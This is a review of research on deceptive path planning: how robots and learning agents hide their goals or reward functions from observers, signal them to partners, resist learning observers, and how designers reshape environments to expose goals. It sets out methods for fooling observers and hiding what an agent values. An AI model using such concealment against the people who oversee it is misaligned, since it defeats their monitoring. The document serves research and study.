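All three routes have the same last deceptive point, two steps from the left corner. The extra moves do not keep the goal hidden any closer to that corner, but they make the observer wrong instead of unsure. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* defines illegibility as one minus the legibility score, which ranks the longest route as most illegible because the score ignores length. The adjustable diffusion system described earlier similarly uses the low end of a legibility ranking when a user asks it to conceal the goal.

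The longest route passes through the right corner. Masters and Sardina note that a person would see at once that the corner was not the goal, because the agent did not stop there. Like the goal-inference formula, their automated observer ignores the route taken so far, so it cannot identify the real goal until the last deceptive point.

They compared five ways of planning a route on 50 problems, using video game maps with three extra candidate goals placed at random. They checked the routes at several points before the radius past which every route is truthful.

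| Planning method | Average cost | Routes deceptive halfway to the radius | Routes deceptive just before the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient route | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Shortest route through the tipping point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Same, but favouring the decoy's side | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| Same, but avoiding all truthful points | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

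Going to the decoy first made the journey 74 per cent longer than the most efficient route. Avoiding truthful points kept the goal hidden just as far along the route and added only 15 per cent. This method took about 700 times as long to compute as the plain route through the tipping point, mainly because the program recalculated the probabilities at each location. Calculating them once for the whole map would remove most of the delay.

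The comparison was simulated, and the planner and the test used the same model of the observer, so the 100 per cent figures follow from how the planner chose its routes. The route lengths are more informative because they show that an agent can hide its goal from this observer without a long detour.

### Three deceptive motions

*An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2014) presents a model for planning deceptive robot movements, and their *Deceptive robot motion* (2015) adds more experiments with people. The model uses the same observer as the legibility planner but changes what the robot maximises.

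An exaggerating motion maximises the probability of a decoy, so the hand swings out on the decoy's side before turning back. A switching motion makes the decoy more probable in the first and third quarters of the movement and the true goal more probable in the second and fourth. An ambiguous motion keeps the probabilities of the decoy and the true goal as close together as possible. With two objects side by side, the hand moves up the middle and turns towards the true goal at the end, much like the up-first path.

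The researchers had six novices draw deceptive paths for a simple moving character. The paths exaggerated towards a decoy in 67 per cent of cases, switched between goals in 14 per cent and stayed ambiguous in 5 per cent. In 7 per cent, they went directly to the decoy and then to the true goal.

The researchers then showed 313 people short clips of a moving dot. Each person saw one type of motion, stopped at one of six points, and named the goal. The exaggerating motion misled people most, followed by the ambiguous and then the switching motion, and all the differences were statistically significant. Many viewers of the ambiguous motion were unsure, but a surprising number felt certain that the dot was heading for one object when it was moving straight up the middle. A path that is ambiguous in the model can therefore still leave a person confident, rightly or wrongly.

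In another test, with 234 people, the planner's exaggerating motion fooled most viewers until near the end, but at the last of three points 65 per cent named the correct goal. The planner smooths its paths, so the dot had to start turning back early. A novice's design in which the dot hovered around the decoy fooled people for longer.

The method also worked in a test with 120 people and a robot arm with seven joints. People who were fooled reasoned much as the inverse-planning model assumes. They thought the start of the movement would be inefficient if the robot wanted the other bottle. When the arm turned towards the true target, some explained this away, for example as the arm adjusting its angle to grasp the decoy.

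Twelve other people played a game in which they had to predict which of two bottles the robot would take and grab it first. The robot moved directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Seven players thought it had misled them on purpose. Of the other five, three attributed the odd movement to how the arm worked, and two thought a programmer had designed it by hand. Players rated the robot as a better opponent afterwards but trusted it less. Both changes were significant, but the group was too small to show reliably how much they depended on whether players thought the deception was deliberate.

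### Why a regular decoy gives the goal away

Those players faced deception only once. In another of the studies, a participant who had to deceive people with their own arm movements thought that exaggerating in a game would make an opponent suspicious.

Suppose the agent on the grid always takes its first step towards the corner it does not want. After a step to the right, a naive observer gives the left corner a probability of 0.12, but an informed observer, who knows this policy, gives it a probability of 1, because only an agent going left starts by going right. The detour adds two moves to the agent's path without hiding its goal from the informed observer.

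Always visiting a decoy first reveals less when there are more possible goals. If there are five equally likely goals and the agent always visits a random false one first, an observer who knows this can rule out only that one, and the chance of guessing correctly rises from 1 in 5 to 1 in 4. Masters and Sardina's planner instead selects the decoy that gives the smallest radius, so an observer who repeats the calculation for each possible goal may be able to rule out more goals.

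Dragan and colleagues suggest that a robot that has to deceive a person repeatedly should sometimes tell the truth. They treat each encounter as a game in which the robot signals either its true goal or a decoy, and the person either trusts the signal or assumes the opposite. The robot wins if the person is wrong. Its best strategy is to lie half the time at random, because then the person gains nothing by either trusting or distrusting the signal.

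The grid shows why an agent that randomises should lie half the time. If both corners are equally likely and the agent lies with probability q, an informed observer who sees a step to the right assigns probability q to the left corner. At q = 0.5, the observer learns nothing from the step. Lying takes eight moves and telling the truth takes six, so the agent averages seven. Going up first, whichever corner the agent wants, also hides the goal from this observer and always takes six moves, so randomising has no advantage here.

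Dragan and colleagues tested this with people by comparing exaggerating motion, ambiguous motion and the randomised strategy over a series of encounters. They report that exaggeration, the best choice for a single encounter, stopped working when the robot had to deceive repeatedly. The section "How much of a private goal to reveal over repeated encounters" covers the theory of such repeated games.

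### The price of secrecy

Tsitsiklis and Xu (2018), in *Delay-Predictability Trade-offs in Reaching a Secret Goal*, work out, for a simple game, how much time an agent must spend to keep its goal secret from an adversary who knows its strategy. The agent moves between connected places, one of which is its goal. The adversary also knows the map and all the agent's moves so far, but not the goal or the outcome of any random choices the agent has yet to reveal. The adversary may guess the goal once, at any time up to the agent's arrival, and wins if the guess is correct.

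Let w be the average number of steps the agent is willing to take, and d the largest number of steps separating any two places on the map. If every place is equally likely to be the goal, then the adversary's chance of winning against the agent's best strategy satisfies

1 ÷ (2w + 1) ≤ chance of winning ≤ 2 ÷ (w − d)

This holds when w is larger than d and no larger than the number of places. If d is small compared with w, the two limits differ by at most a factor of about four, and halving the adversary's chance takes roughly twice as long.

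The lower limit comes from a simple strategy for the adversary, who waits until the agent's most likely arrival time and names the place where the agent is standing. If the agent takes w steps on average, at least one arrival time must have a probability of 1 ÷ (2w + 1) or more, so the guess is correct with at least that probability.

For the upper limit, Tsitsiklis and Xu give the agent a strategy that works even if it announces its route. The strategy uses a round tour that visits every place, some possibly more than once. The agent randomly picks a stretch of the tour that contains its goal, walks to the start of that stretch and follows it until it reaches the goal. The adversary knows the stretch but has little reason to favour one place on it over another. Getting to the stretch can take up to d steps, which leaves w − d steps for hiding.

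If any of the 25 squares on the grid could be the goal, then d is 8. An agent that allows 16 steps on average can keep the adversary's chance of guessing the goal at or below 2 ÷ 8, or 25 per cent. With 24 steps, this limit falls to 12.5 per cent. The agent cannot reduce the chance below 4 per cent, because the adversary can always pick one of the 25 squares at random before the agent moves.

Tsitsiklis and Xu proved the bound mathematically and also ran simulations on random maps with 100 places, where the adversary's success fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the time the agent took. Their proof assumes the agent can travel in both directions along every connection and every step costs the same. The limits are also much farther apart when some places are much more likely to be the goal than others.

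If the agent goes up first on the two-corner grid, the adversary in this game can always name the agent's goal by waiting to see which way it turns in the top row. The agent can reduce the adversary's chance of being right to 50 per cent by choosing at random which corner to visit first, and going on to the other if the first is not its goal. Half of its journeys then take six moves and half take ten, an average of eight.

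Hiding from this adversary on this grid therefore takes two extra moves. Going up first was enough in the previous section's race because the rival also had to travel to the goal. Whether it is enough to hide the goal until two steps from the end depends on what the observer can do in the remaining time.

### Hiding a reward function

An agent may want to hide what it values as well as where it is going. For example, a delivery robot might be willing to accept more risk to save time, and a rival who learned this could exploit it. In reinforcement learning, this means hiding the agent's reward function, which defines how much each outcome is worth to it.

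Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, describe how this approach extends goal inference. The observer has a list of possible reward functions and checks how well each one explains the agent's actions. For a candidate r, the observer calculates

shortfall(r) = Σ [Q_r(chosen action) − Q_r(best action)]

where Q_r is the total reward the agent could expect after taking an action if r were its true reward function. The sum covers all the actions seen so far. It is zero if every action was the best one for r, and negative otherwise. The shortfall takes the place of minus the wasted cost in the goal-inference formula.

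On the grid, with a penalty of 1 for each move and no discounting, the two methods agree because the lost reward equals the number of wasted moves. If each move had a penalty of 10, a step to the left would have a shortfall of −20 for the right corner, and the observer would be almost certain that the goal was the left one. The scale of the reward therefore affects how much the observer infers from a move.

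An agent using the Ambiguity Model, published in 2021, chooses actions that keep several reward functions plausible to an observer. This requires the value of each action under every candidate reward function, including those the agent isn't pursuing. The Deceptive Exploration Ambiguity Model, published in 2023, extends the idea to agents that have no model of their surroundings and must learn by trial and error. Both methods assume that the agent knows how the observer makes inferences, which the information penalty in the previous section does not require.

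### Observers that learn

An observer that watches the same agent repeatedly can learn to recognise even a well-disguised habit. Cao and colleagues tested this in simulation on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares, with large obstacles and five candidate goals. The observer was a neural network initially trained to recognise goals from efficient paths. In each of 400 rounds, it received the first 40 to 60 per cent of the agent's path and gave a probability for each goal. It was then updated using the whole path and the true goal. A round ended if the agent reached any candidate goal, so it could not mislead the observer by walking through a decoy.

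The researchers compared five agents. One went directly to its goal, another used the Ambiguity Model, and a third used that model's 2023 extension. A fourth adjusted its policy after each round, based on the probability the observer had assigned to its true goal. It tended to fall behind because each adjustment was suited to the observer from the previous round, and the observer had learned more since then.

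The fifth agent used the researchers' own method, Deceptive Meta Planning. It also adjusted its policy after each round, but after every second round it changed the starting point for its next adjustments. The aim was a policy it could adapt quickly as the observer improved, rather than one that worked only against the current observer.

At first, the Ambiguity Model worked fairly well because the observer had seen only efficient paths. But its routes changed little, and the observer learned to recognise them. By the final round, the observer identified the goals of the other four agents early in their journeys. The agent using Deceptive Meta Planning kept the probability of its true goal lowest throughout the 400 rounds, though its paths were slightly longer. Its routes also became more varied, while those of the agent that adjusted only after each round stayed close together. The researchers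 repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds.

The method depends on information that a real opponent would probably not share. After each round, the agent received the probability the observer had assigned to each of the five goals. A convoy would usually see only what its enemy did, and could infer much less from that about how close the enemy was to guessing correctly. The observer also made only one small update per round, so hiding the goal from a faster learner might be harder.

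Cao and colleagues offer a proof that their method anticipates how the observer will change. The proof relies on a term for how the agent's current path affects the observer's next update. To save computing time, they ran an approximation that leaves out second-order terms. The experiments therefore support this approximate version of the method but do not confirm the explanation in the proof.

### Observers that intervene

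In most of this work, the observer only watches. But the convoy's enemy will act on a guess, so what matters is the enemy's belief when the assassin sets out. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) mentions a planner from 2025 that changes the agent's path according to a model of how an adversary may intervene.

Suppose the observer in the grid example can put a barrier in front of one corner after the third move, and getting around it takes six extra moves. The left-first path takes 12 moves, because the observer correctly blocks the left corner. On the up-first path, the observer has to choose at random, so the agent takes nine moves on average. If the agent begins with one step to the right, a naive observer blocks the wrong corner and the agent arrives in eight moves.

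The decoy is worthwhile here only because the barrier adds six moves. If it added four, the up-first path and the decoy would both take eight moves on average. The decoy also stops helping if the observer waits until the agent has turned towards its true goal. An informed observer who recognises the decoy will block the left corner straight away, and with the six-move barrier the agent then needs 14 moves, more than if it had not tried to hide its goal.

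Cao and colleagues also simulated pirates that moved towards whichever goal the observer rated most likely and tried to catch the agent on the way. They took the agents and observers from the earlier experiment after 50, 200 and 400 rounds of practice, and ran 100 trials for each combination. The pirates caught every type of agent more often as the observers gained experience, but they caught the one using Deceptive Meta Planning least often at each stage. The pirates always took the shortest route to the most likely goal, so these trials do not show how the agent would do against pursuers that wait or split up.

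### Deception by a team

Fang and colleagues designed a planner for several agents that divide the work of deceiving an observer. It plans only a few moves ahead. It lists the possible sequences of moves, scores each one, and picks one at random, with better scores making a sequence more likely to be picked. A sequence scores better if it brings an agent closer to its true goal or a decoy, and the designer can change the weight of each during the journey. After a few moves, the planner starts again from the agents' new positions, so it can respond if an obstacle appears or a goal moves.

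When agents must coordinate closely, the planner has to consider combinations of their moves. An agent with four possible moves at each step and a three-move horizon has 64 possible sequences. Four such agents have nearly 17 million combinations, although the planner can discard unpromising ones.

In one simulation, two agents shared 1,500 units of energy and could use up to 450 on movement that did not help them reach their goals. When one agent needed less energy to move than the other, it made the larger detours. In another simulation, two pairs of robots carried rigid bars through doorways. One pair went directly to its door, while the other headed for the same door before turning to a second one.

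Fang and colleagues compared their planner with another method in only one, single-agent example. The new planner's paths closely followed the route from an earlier planner that optimises the whole journey at once when randomness was low, and varied more around that route when randomness was higher. They note that studies with people had supported the earlier planner's deceptions. Their own results come only from simulations with a passive observer, and they did not measure how often an observer would guess the goal correctly.

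Randomly varying an agent's paths does not necessarily hide its goal from an informed observer. In one single-agent test with one true goal and one decoy, the agent's movement, averaged over the journey, pointed more towards the decoy in all 500 simulated paths. Although the paths differed, an observer who knew that the agent always favoured the decoy could infer which goal was real.

The same problem affects the volleyball example. Three attackers run towards one side of the court to draw the blockers away, while a fourth keeps a route open on the other side, where the real attack will come. The planner varies which player takes the fourth role, so blockers cannot rely on watching one person. But if the team always sends three players to the false side, blockers who notice the pattern can identify that side by counting the runners.

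## Friendly and hostile observers watching at once

Volleyball attackers trying to mislead the blockers must not also mislead the teammate who will pass them the ball. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives a similar example from soccer, in which a player's feint should confuse an opponent while signalling to a teammate. The book adds that an agent may have to be less clear to its friends to hide more from its adversaries.

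The same behaviour can inform a partner and leave a rival uncertain only if the two differ in what they see, what they know or how they reason. In the goal-inference formula, an observer's conclusion depends on the path they see, their prior beliefs and what they expect the agent to minimise. Two observers who share all three assign the same probabilities to the agent's possible goals.

### Counting the goals that remain

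*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) describes an observer who never sees the agent's actions directly, only an observation that each action produces, such as a signal from a sensor in a robot's gripper. Several actions can produce the same observation. The observer keeps a list of every situation the agent could be in, given the observations so far. When the plan ends, the observer counts the candidate goals that fit at least one situation on the list. A k-ambiguous plan leaves at least k such goals, and a j-legible plan leaves at most j.

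On the five-by-five grid, one route can hide the agent's goal from a rival while revealing it to a partner. Suppose the rival's sensor shows only whether each move is horizontal or vertical, while the partner's shows only whether it is "up or right" or "down or left". The agent takes the left-first path to the top left corner. The rival sees two horizontal moves and then four vertical ones, which fit the mirror-image route to the top right corner equally well, so the plan is 2-ambiguous. The partner sees "down or left" twice and then "up or right" four times. The agent cannot go down from the bottom row, so the partner knows that it went left twice. Four more moves from there cannot take it to the top right corner, so the plan is 1-legible to the partner.

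If the partner also uses the goal-inference formula, it considers the left corner much more likely from the first step, while the rival's probability for each corner stays at 0.50 until the end. Even an informed rival learns nothing about the goal, as long as the agent takes the mirror-image route whenever it wants the right corner. The rival's observations are then the same for either goal, which meets the condition that Chakraborti and colleagues call security. If both observers had the same sensor, they would end with the same number of possible goals, either one or two.

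Counting goals doesn't account for how early an observer could have ruled them out, or how odd the plans for reaching them would be. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, a robot has to put block A on block B, and the observer can see what type of action it takes but not which block it handles. The efficient plan takes six actions. The 3-ambiguous plan takes 12, because the robot finishes its real task and then moves other blocks until the observations also fit two decoy goals. An observer who expected efficient behaviour might not consider the three goals equally likely, but the count gives them equal weight. The method also assumes that the observer has no access to the planning process. If the observer might have access, Kulkarni and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the planner's search.

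The researchers demonstrated both concealing and revealing plans on a real robot that was adding sugar to a cup, with salt as the other possible ingredient. To conceal the ingredient, the robot asked a person to stir. The researchers assumed that a distracted person would notice only that the robot had picked something up. To reveal the ingredient, the robot asked the person to pass the sugar. An agent can therefore choose actions that change what an observer sees, although the researchers did not measure whether the distraction worked on people.

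### Planning for a friend and a rival together

*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) extended the framework to two observers with different sensors. In its example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, so there are six possible pairs. Two of the packages are at factory A and two are at factory B. The friend has a barcode database that shows which factory a package came from, while the rival cannot tell the packages apart. If the truck takes one package from each factory, four pairs remain possible for the friend, and if it takes both from factory A, only one pair does. All six pairs remain possible for the rival in both cases.

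They score a plan by its goal difference:

goal difference = (goals left for rival − goals left for friend) ÷ (number of goals − 1)

Taking one package from each factory scores (6 − 4) ÷ 5 = 0.4, and taking both from factory A scores 1. The researchers also prove a result that assumes perfectly rational observers and equally probable goals. If the plan leaves the rival with at least k possible goals and the friend with at most j, the rival's chance of identifying the true goal is at most 1/k, and the friend's is at least 1/j.

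They tested two ways of finding such plans on 30 problems from each of six kinds of task. An integer-programming solver looks for the plan with the greatest goal difference within a fixed number of steps. A faster search stops at the first plan that meets preset values of k and j. On the three simpler kinds of task, the solver's plans had greater goal differences, but the search produced shorter plans. An ordinary planner that ignored both observers was fastest, but its plans had the lowest goal differences.

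The solver could not handle the three harder kinds of task, and the search ran out of time on 7 of those 90 problems. The search's average goal differences were 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36. With five candidate goals per problem, this left the rival with only about one to one and a half more possible goals than the friend, which was still better than planners designed for a friend alone or a rival alone achieved. The gap also depended on the researchers' choice of sensors. The friend's sensor helped narrow down which objects the agent was handling, and the rival's showed only the type of action.

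### Regions of view and degrees of loyalty

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* applies the same idea to continuous movement, with a planner called DUBIOUS. Each observer sees the robot only inside a fixed region and has a motive between −1, for fully hostile, and 1, for fully friendly. The aim is to find the path with the highest total:

total = Σ M × legibility (friendly observers) + Σ |M| × (1 − legibility) (hostile observers)

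M is the observer's motive, and legibility is Dragan and Srinivasa's score for the part of the path that the observer sees. DUBIOUS starts from a straight line and runs for 1,000 rounds. In each round, it generates 100 randomly altered versions of the path and uses their scores to improve it. The score can jump when the path crosses the edge of a region, so a gradient-based planner would fail, but this method still works. The user chooses in advance whether the robot responds to hostile observers by moving towards a decoy or by staying out of their sight.

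The table gives legibility scores from the simulations with two observers.

| Layout | Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views overlap in part (motives 1 and −1) | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Out of hostile view | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friend's view inside hostile view (motives 1 and −0.25) | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
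| Hostile view inside friend's view (motives 0.25 and −1) | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

In the first layout, the robot could cross the friend's region without entering the hostile observer's. The friend's score rose from 0.438 to 0.540. The hostile observer saw nothing, so its score was zero by convention, although it could still guess. The decoy path was about as clear to the friend, but it briefly entered the hostile observer's view. That path did little to promote the decoy, which scored 0.021 with the hostile observer, compared with 0.057 on the straight path.

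When one observer's view lay entirely inside the other's, the friend's legibility score fell almost exactly as much as the hostile observer's. The formula for the total explains why the planner can do little to separate the two scores. If two observers have identical views, they have the same legibility score, so no path can be clear to the friend and unclear to the hostile observer. The total then depends only on that score times the sum of their motives, and the best path is as clear as possible if that sum is positive and as unclear as possible if it is negative.

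By this reasoning, DUBIOUS produced a poor path in the second layout. The motives added up to 0.75 and the views were nearly the same, so the robot should have made its goal clearer. Instead, it moved slightly towards a decoy, and the total fell from 0.57 on the straight path to 0.54, possibly because DUBIOUS does not optimise the total directly. The cost function it uses instead rewards the probability of a decoy and averages over the observers who can see each point. In the third layout, where the hostile motive was stronger, the decoy path raised the total from 0.68 to 0.72.

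The paths also become more extreme the longer the planner runs, much as Dragan and Srinivasa's did without a cap on trajectory cost, so the user has to tune the settings. The simulated rooms contained no obstacles, the observers stayed still, and the planner knew their views and motives in advance. Unlike the restaurant study, these simulations involved no people, so the scores apply only to the model's observers.

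### Partners who know more than the rival

A partner and a rival can see the same movements and draw different conclusions if the partner knows something more. *Hiding Leader's Identity in Leader-Follower Navigation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deka, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes a team of simulated robots that has to reach a place only its leader knows. The robots cannot exchange messages, so the followers, who know which robot is the leader, have to take their direction from its movements. An adversary sees every robot's position but does not know which one is the leader, and wants to identify the leader in order to disable it.

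The researchers first trained a team of six robots solely to reach its goal, then trained a neural network to pick out the leader, which it did correctly 99 per cent of the time. They then trained a new team and penalised every robot whenever the network identified the leader. The new team still reached its goals, with slightly lower rewards. Its leader moved within the group, and sometimes a follower appeared to be in front.

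The researchers tested the disguise on people by showing 50 videos to each participant, with about 30 participants per method. People identified the leader less accurately and less confidently in the new team than in the three alternatives. One alternative used an earlier method that other researchers had tuned to deceive a neural network. People found that team's leader more easily than the leader of the team that had not tried to hide its leader, so a disguise that works on one observer may fail on another.

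The network had learned only from the first team's movements, so the experiment does not show how long the disguise would last against a network that also trained on the new team. The disguise also hides only who is leading, so an adversary could still try to infer the team's destination from the movement of the whole group.

### Private channels

An agent can also tell its partner the goal privately and use its movements only to mislead the rival. Engineers who design secure radio links have studied when such private communication is possible. *Physical Layer Security* (2020) describes one approach that relies on the intended receiver having a better channel than the eavesdropper, and another in which the sender and receiver make a secret key from random information that the eavesdropper at least partly lacks. These correspond to differences in what observers see and what they know. *Wireless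 Information-Theoretic Security* credits Ueli Maurer with proving that two parties can create a secret key by communicating in public, even if the eavesdropper has the better channel, as long as they can be sure who sent each message.

On the grid, the agent and its partner need only one secret coin toss. They toss the coin beforehand and agree that a raised left arm will mean the left corner after heads and the right corner after tails. A rival who doesn't know the toss learns nothing from seeing the arm, because each arm is equally likely whichever corner is the goal. The agent then takes the up-first path. The partner knows the goal from the start, while the rival's estimate stays at 0.50 for four moves. The pair need a new toss for each journey, because a rival who sees where the agent ends up can work out the old one.

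A private channel can also make an agent more believable. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied claims that bring the sender no direct gain or loss and that listeners cannot check. Suppose a sender gains 10 points if a friendly listener learns the truth and 15 if a hostile listener believes a lie. In private, the sender has no reason to lie to the friend. In public, a lie that both listeners believed would gain 15 points and lose 10, so the friend can no longer trust the sender. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. If the sender instead gained 25 points when the friend learned the truth, a public lie would lose more than it gained, and even the hostile listener could trust the message.

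Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested these predictions with 48 students, using the same payoffs.

| Game | Sender told the truth | Friend acted on message | Hostile listener acted on message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, friend's choice worth 10 | 97% | 97% | – |
| Public, friend's choice worth 10 | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| Public, friend's choice worth 25 | 92% | 97% | 17% |

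With 10 points at stake, friendly listeners stopped trusting the sender when a hostile listener was added, as the theory predicts. But senders lied less than expected, and friendly listeners were more suspicious than necessary. A friendly listener who always acted on the message would have been right in about 80 per cent of rounds.

With 25 points at stake, both listeners received the same true message, but only the friendly one learned from it. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that hostile listeners considered only their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the friend, whose presence kept the sender honest. An agent could not rely on hostile listeners making this mistake for long, because players tended to act more as the theory predicts as they gained experience.

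### Leaks and misjudged loyalties

All these methods assume that observers don't share what they learn. If the friend in the truck example tells the rival which factory the packages came from, the rival can narrow six possible pairs to one. Two observers can also combine what they know to learn something neither could alone. Someone who saw only the raised arm and someone who knew only the coin toss result would each still give both corners a probability of 0.50, but by talking they could identify the goal with certainty.

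*Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) calculates how much a leak can reduce a sender's payoff. In one example, a seller sends private recommendations to three possible buyers, who know the seller's policy. If the product is good, the seller recommends it to all three. If it is bad, the seller recommends it to the boldest buyer every time, to a more cautious one half the time and to a sceptic once in a thousand times. The seller earns an average of about 0.9 from a bad product. But if the sceptic shows the others a message advising against buying, they know the product is bad, because the seller never sends that message about a good one, and the seller's average falls to about 0.002.

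The seller can limit the damage by sometimes advising against a good product at random, so that one leaked message no longer proves anything. The seller must then also recommend a bad product less often, and earns about 0.22 from it whether or not a message leaks. An agent that uses a private signal for only one goal is open to the same kind of leak. Using the signal for other goals too would protect the agent, but an honest partner would learn less from it.

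The more possible leaks a sender guards against, the more of its payoff it loses. For some kinds of payoff, guarding against each additional leak halves what the sender can keep. In the worst cases, private messages become worth no more than public ones when the number of leaks is proportional to the logarithm of the number of receivers. For other payoffs, the loss grows only in proportion to the number of leaks.

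An agent can also be wrong about who its friends are. If the friend in the truck example is secretly hostile, the planner has revealed to an enemy exactly which packages the truck is carrying. If the planner mistakes a friend for a rival, the friend is left with six possibilities.

DUBIOUS treats loyalties as known, but its formula suggests how to handle uncertain ones. An observer who is fully friendly with probability p, and otherwise fully hostile, affects the choice of path exactly as an observer with a known motive of 2p − 1 would. For example, a 75 per cent chance of loyalty corresponds to a motive of 0.5. The agent should therefore conceal its goal from anyone more likely to be hostile than friendly. This assumes that an enemy who learns the goal does as much harm as an informed friend does good. If the harm were three times as great, the agent should reveal its goal only to an observer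 more than 75 per cent likely to be friendly.

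## Changing the surroundings so that goals show earlier or later

The methods so far change how an agent acts. Someone who controls the space can instead change its layout so that agents reveal where they are going without trying to. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) treats this as a planning problem. In its example, security staff in an airport hall want to know early whether a passenger is heading for the domestic or the international gates. The staff don't control how passengers walk, but they can put up barriers.

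### How long an efficient agent can hide its goal

Worst-case distinctiveness is the greatest number of steps an agent can take on an efficient route before the route reveals its goal. To find it, a designer compares all the shortest routes to each goal and measures the longest opening sequence that routes to two different goals share.

The airport hall has the same layout as the five-by-five grid. From the middle of the bottom row, a shortest route to either corner can begin with four steps up. The next step must be left or right, which reveals the goal, so the value is 4. An agent that starts by going left reveals its goal on its first step, but the designer cannot count on that.

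A single barrier above the starting square reduces the value to 0, because every shortest route must now begin with a step left or right. Five of the 15 shortest routes to each corner remain, and each still takes six steps. Keren and colleagues require that a design not lengthen the shortest route to any goal. Among designs that meet this condition, they look for the lowest value and then the fewest forbidden moves.

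Even when the value is 0, some observers can still be uncertain after one step. The measure treats a goal as ruled out as soon as the agent makes a move that is inefficient for it, but the naive observer gives the left corner a probability of only 0.88 after one step left.

### Making every route look alike

Changing the surroundings so that goals show later protects privacy. On the open grid, an efficient agent can hide its goal for four steps, but it can also give the goal away immediately. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, therefore measure the minimum number of steps for which an efficient agent's goal stays hidden. This minimum is 0 on the open grid, and forbidding four moves raises it to 4.

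One way to make goals show later is to build a wall under the top row with a gap in the middle column. The only shortest route to either corner then goes up four times and turns at the top, and it still takes six steps. As long as the agents take efficient routes, even an informed observer can't tell from the first four steps which corner an agent is heading for. The agents don't need to plan to conceal anything or even know that someone is watching.

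A designer can also make the whole route predictable. A wall above the three middle squares of the bottom row leaves one shortest route to each corner, so an efficient agent's first step reveals its goal and every later step.

### Searching for a design

A program could calculate worst-case distinctiveness by listing and comparing every shortest route, but the number of routes grows quickly. Keren and colleagues found a way to use an ordinary planner instead. They imagine two agents that start together with different goals, and they count each step the agents take together as slightly shorter than a normal step. The shortest joint plan by this count keeps the pair together for as long as possible.

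The discount must be too small to justify a detour. On the grid, two separate six-step routes total 12. With a discount of 0.1 per shared step, moving up together for four steps lowers the total to 11.6. Any detour that kept the agents together for longer would add more to the total than the discount removed, so they part after four steps, which is the value the designer wants. With more than two goals, the program repeats the calculation for each pair.

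Finding the best barriers requires a second search, which tries forbidding one move, then two, and so on. It considers only moves on the pair of routes that currently share the longest opening, because forbidding anything else would leave that pair intact. The table gives average calculation times and the reductions this search found within 30 minutes per problem.

| Task | Time to calculate value, searching routes | Time to calculate value, paired agents | Problems improved | Average reduction, in steps |
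|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 20.3 s | 0.4 s | 21% | 3.45 |
| Planning-competition grid | 7.4 s | 1.4 s | 47% | 3.36 |
| Logistics | 59.6 s | 27.5 s | 14% | 3.46 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 45.6 s | 1.9 s | 9% | 1 |

The reductions could be large, but the search improved fewer than half of the problems in every task. The easy fix on the five-by-five grid works only because many routes are equally short, so the designer can close some without making anyone's journey longer.

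Pozanco and colleagues made the search faster by listing the efficient routes once and then checking each design against the list. On eight competition-grid problems that both methods improved, the two achieved the same reductions, but the new method took 1.1 seconds on average and the older one took 119.9 seconds. Within 15 minutes, the new method improved only about 16 per cent of their 300 problems for each measure of transparency or privacy.

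The list of routes is also a weakness of the method. The researchers capped it at 1,000, but an open ten-by-ten grid has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners. With an incomplete list, the program can miss a shared opening and may not find the best design. Au's *Block-Level Goal Recognition Design* proposes grouping related changes into blocks so that a search can alter a whole region at once.

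### Detours, missing sensors and slips

The single barrier works only if agents are efficient. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, allow each agent two spare steps. This raises the value on the open grid to 6, and the barrier no longer lowers it. An agent can go left, up, up, right, up and up, and reach the middle of the top row with enough steps left to get to either corner.

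Three barriers can bring the value back to 0, for instance by forming the wall above the middle of the bottom row. This holds only if agents do not retrace their steps, since going left and straight back uses exactly two spare moves. An agent with four spare moves could defeat this wall too, by visiting the wrong corner first.

In one version of the grid with the single barrier, gaps in the sensors hide some moves from the observer, so an agent can take one step before its goal shows. Adding a sensor to the right of the entrance brings the number of steps back to 0.

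Keren and colleagues also consider rules that allow an action only under certain conditions. In one example, a robot stacks blocks into one of two arrangements. The observer can hear the gripper but cannot tell what it is doing, so the observer can only count actions, and the value is 3. Adding a sensor to one block lowers the value to 1. If the designer also restricts the gripper so that it can open wider but not close again, the robot must lift the block with the sensor first for one of the arrangements, and the value falls to 0. Forbidding the robot to move a block would not work, because the robot could then no longer complete both arrangements.

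An agent's moves are weaker evidence of its goal when chance affects where it ends up. In a survey also titled *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas describe an agent that reaches the square it intends only 80 per cent of the time. If every failed move took it in the opposite direction, an observer who saw a first step to the right would still assign a probability of 0.20 to the left corner being its goal.

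When actions have random outcomes, researchers replace the longest shared route with the greatest expected cost an agent can incur before its goal shows. In *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems*, Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017) corrected an earlier formula that did not match this definition. They also introduced an average that weights each goal by its likelihood, so that an unlikely goal does not dictate the whole design. In *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents*, Wayllace and Yeoh (2022) combined random outcomes with agents that make a limited number of inefficient choices.

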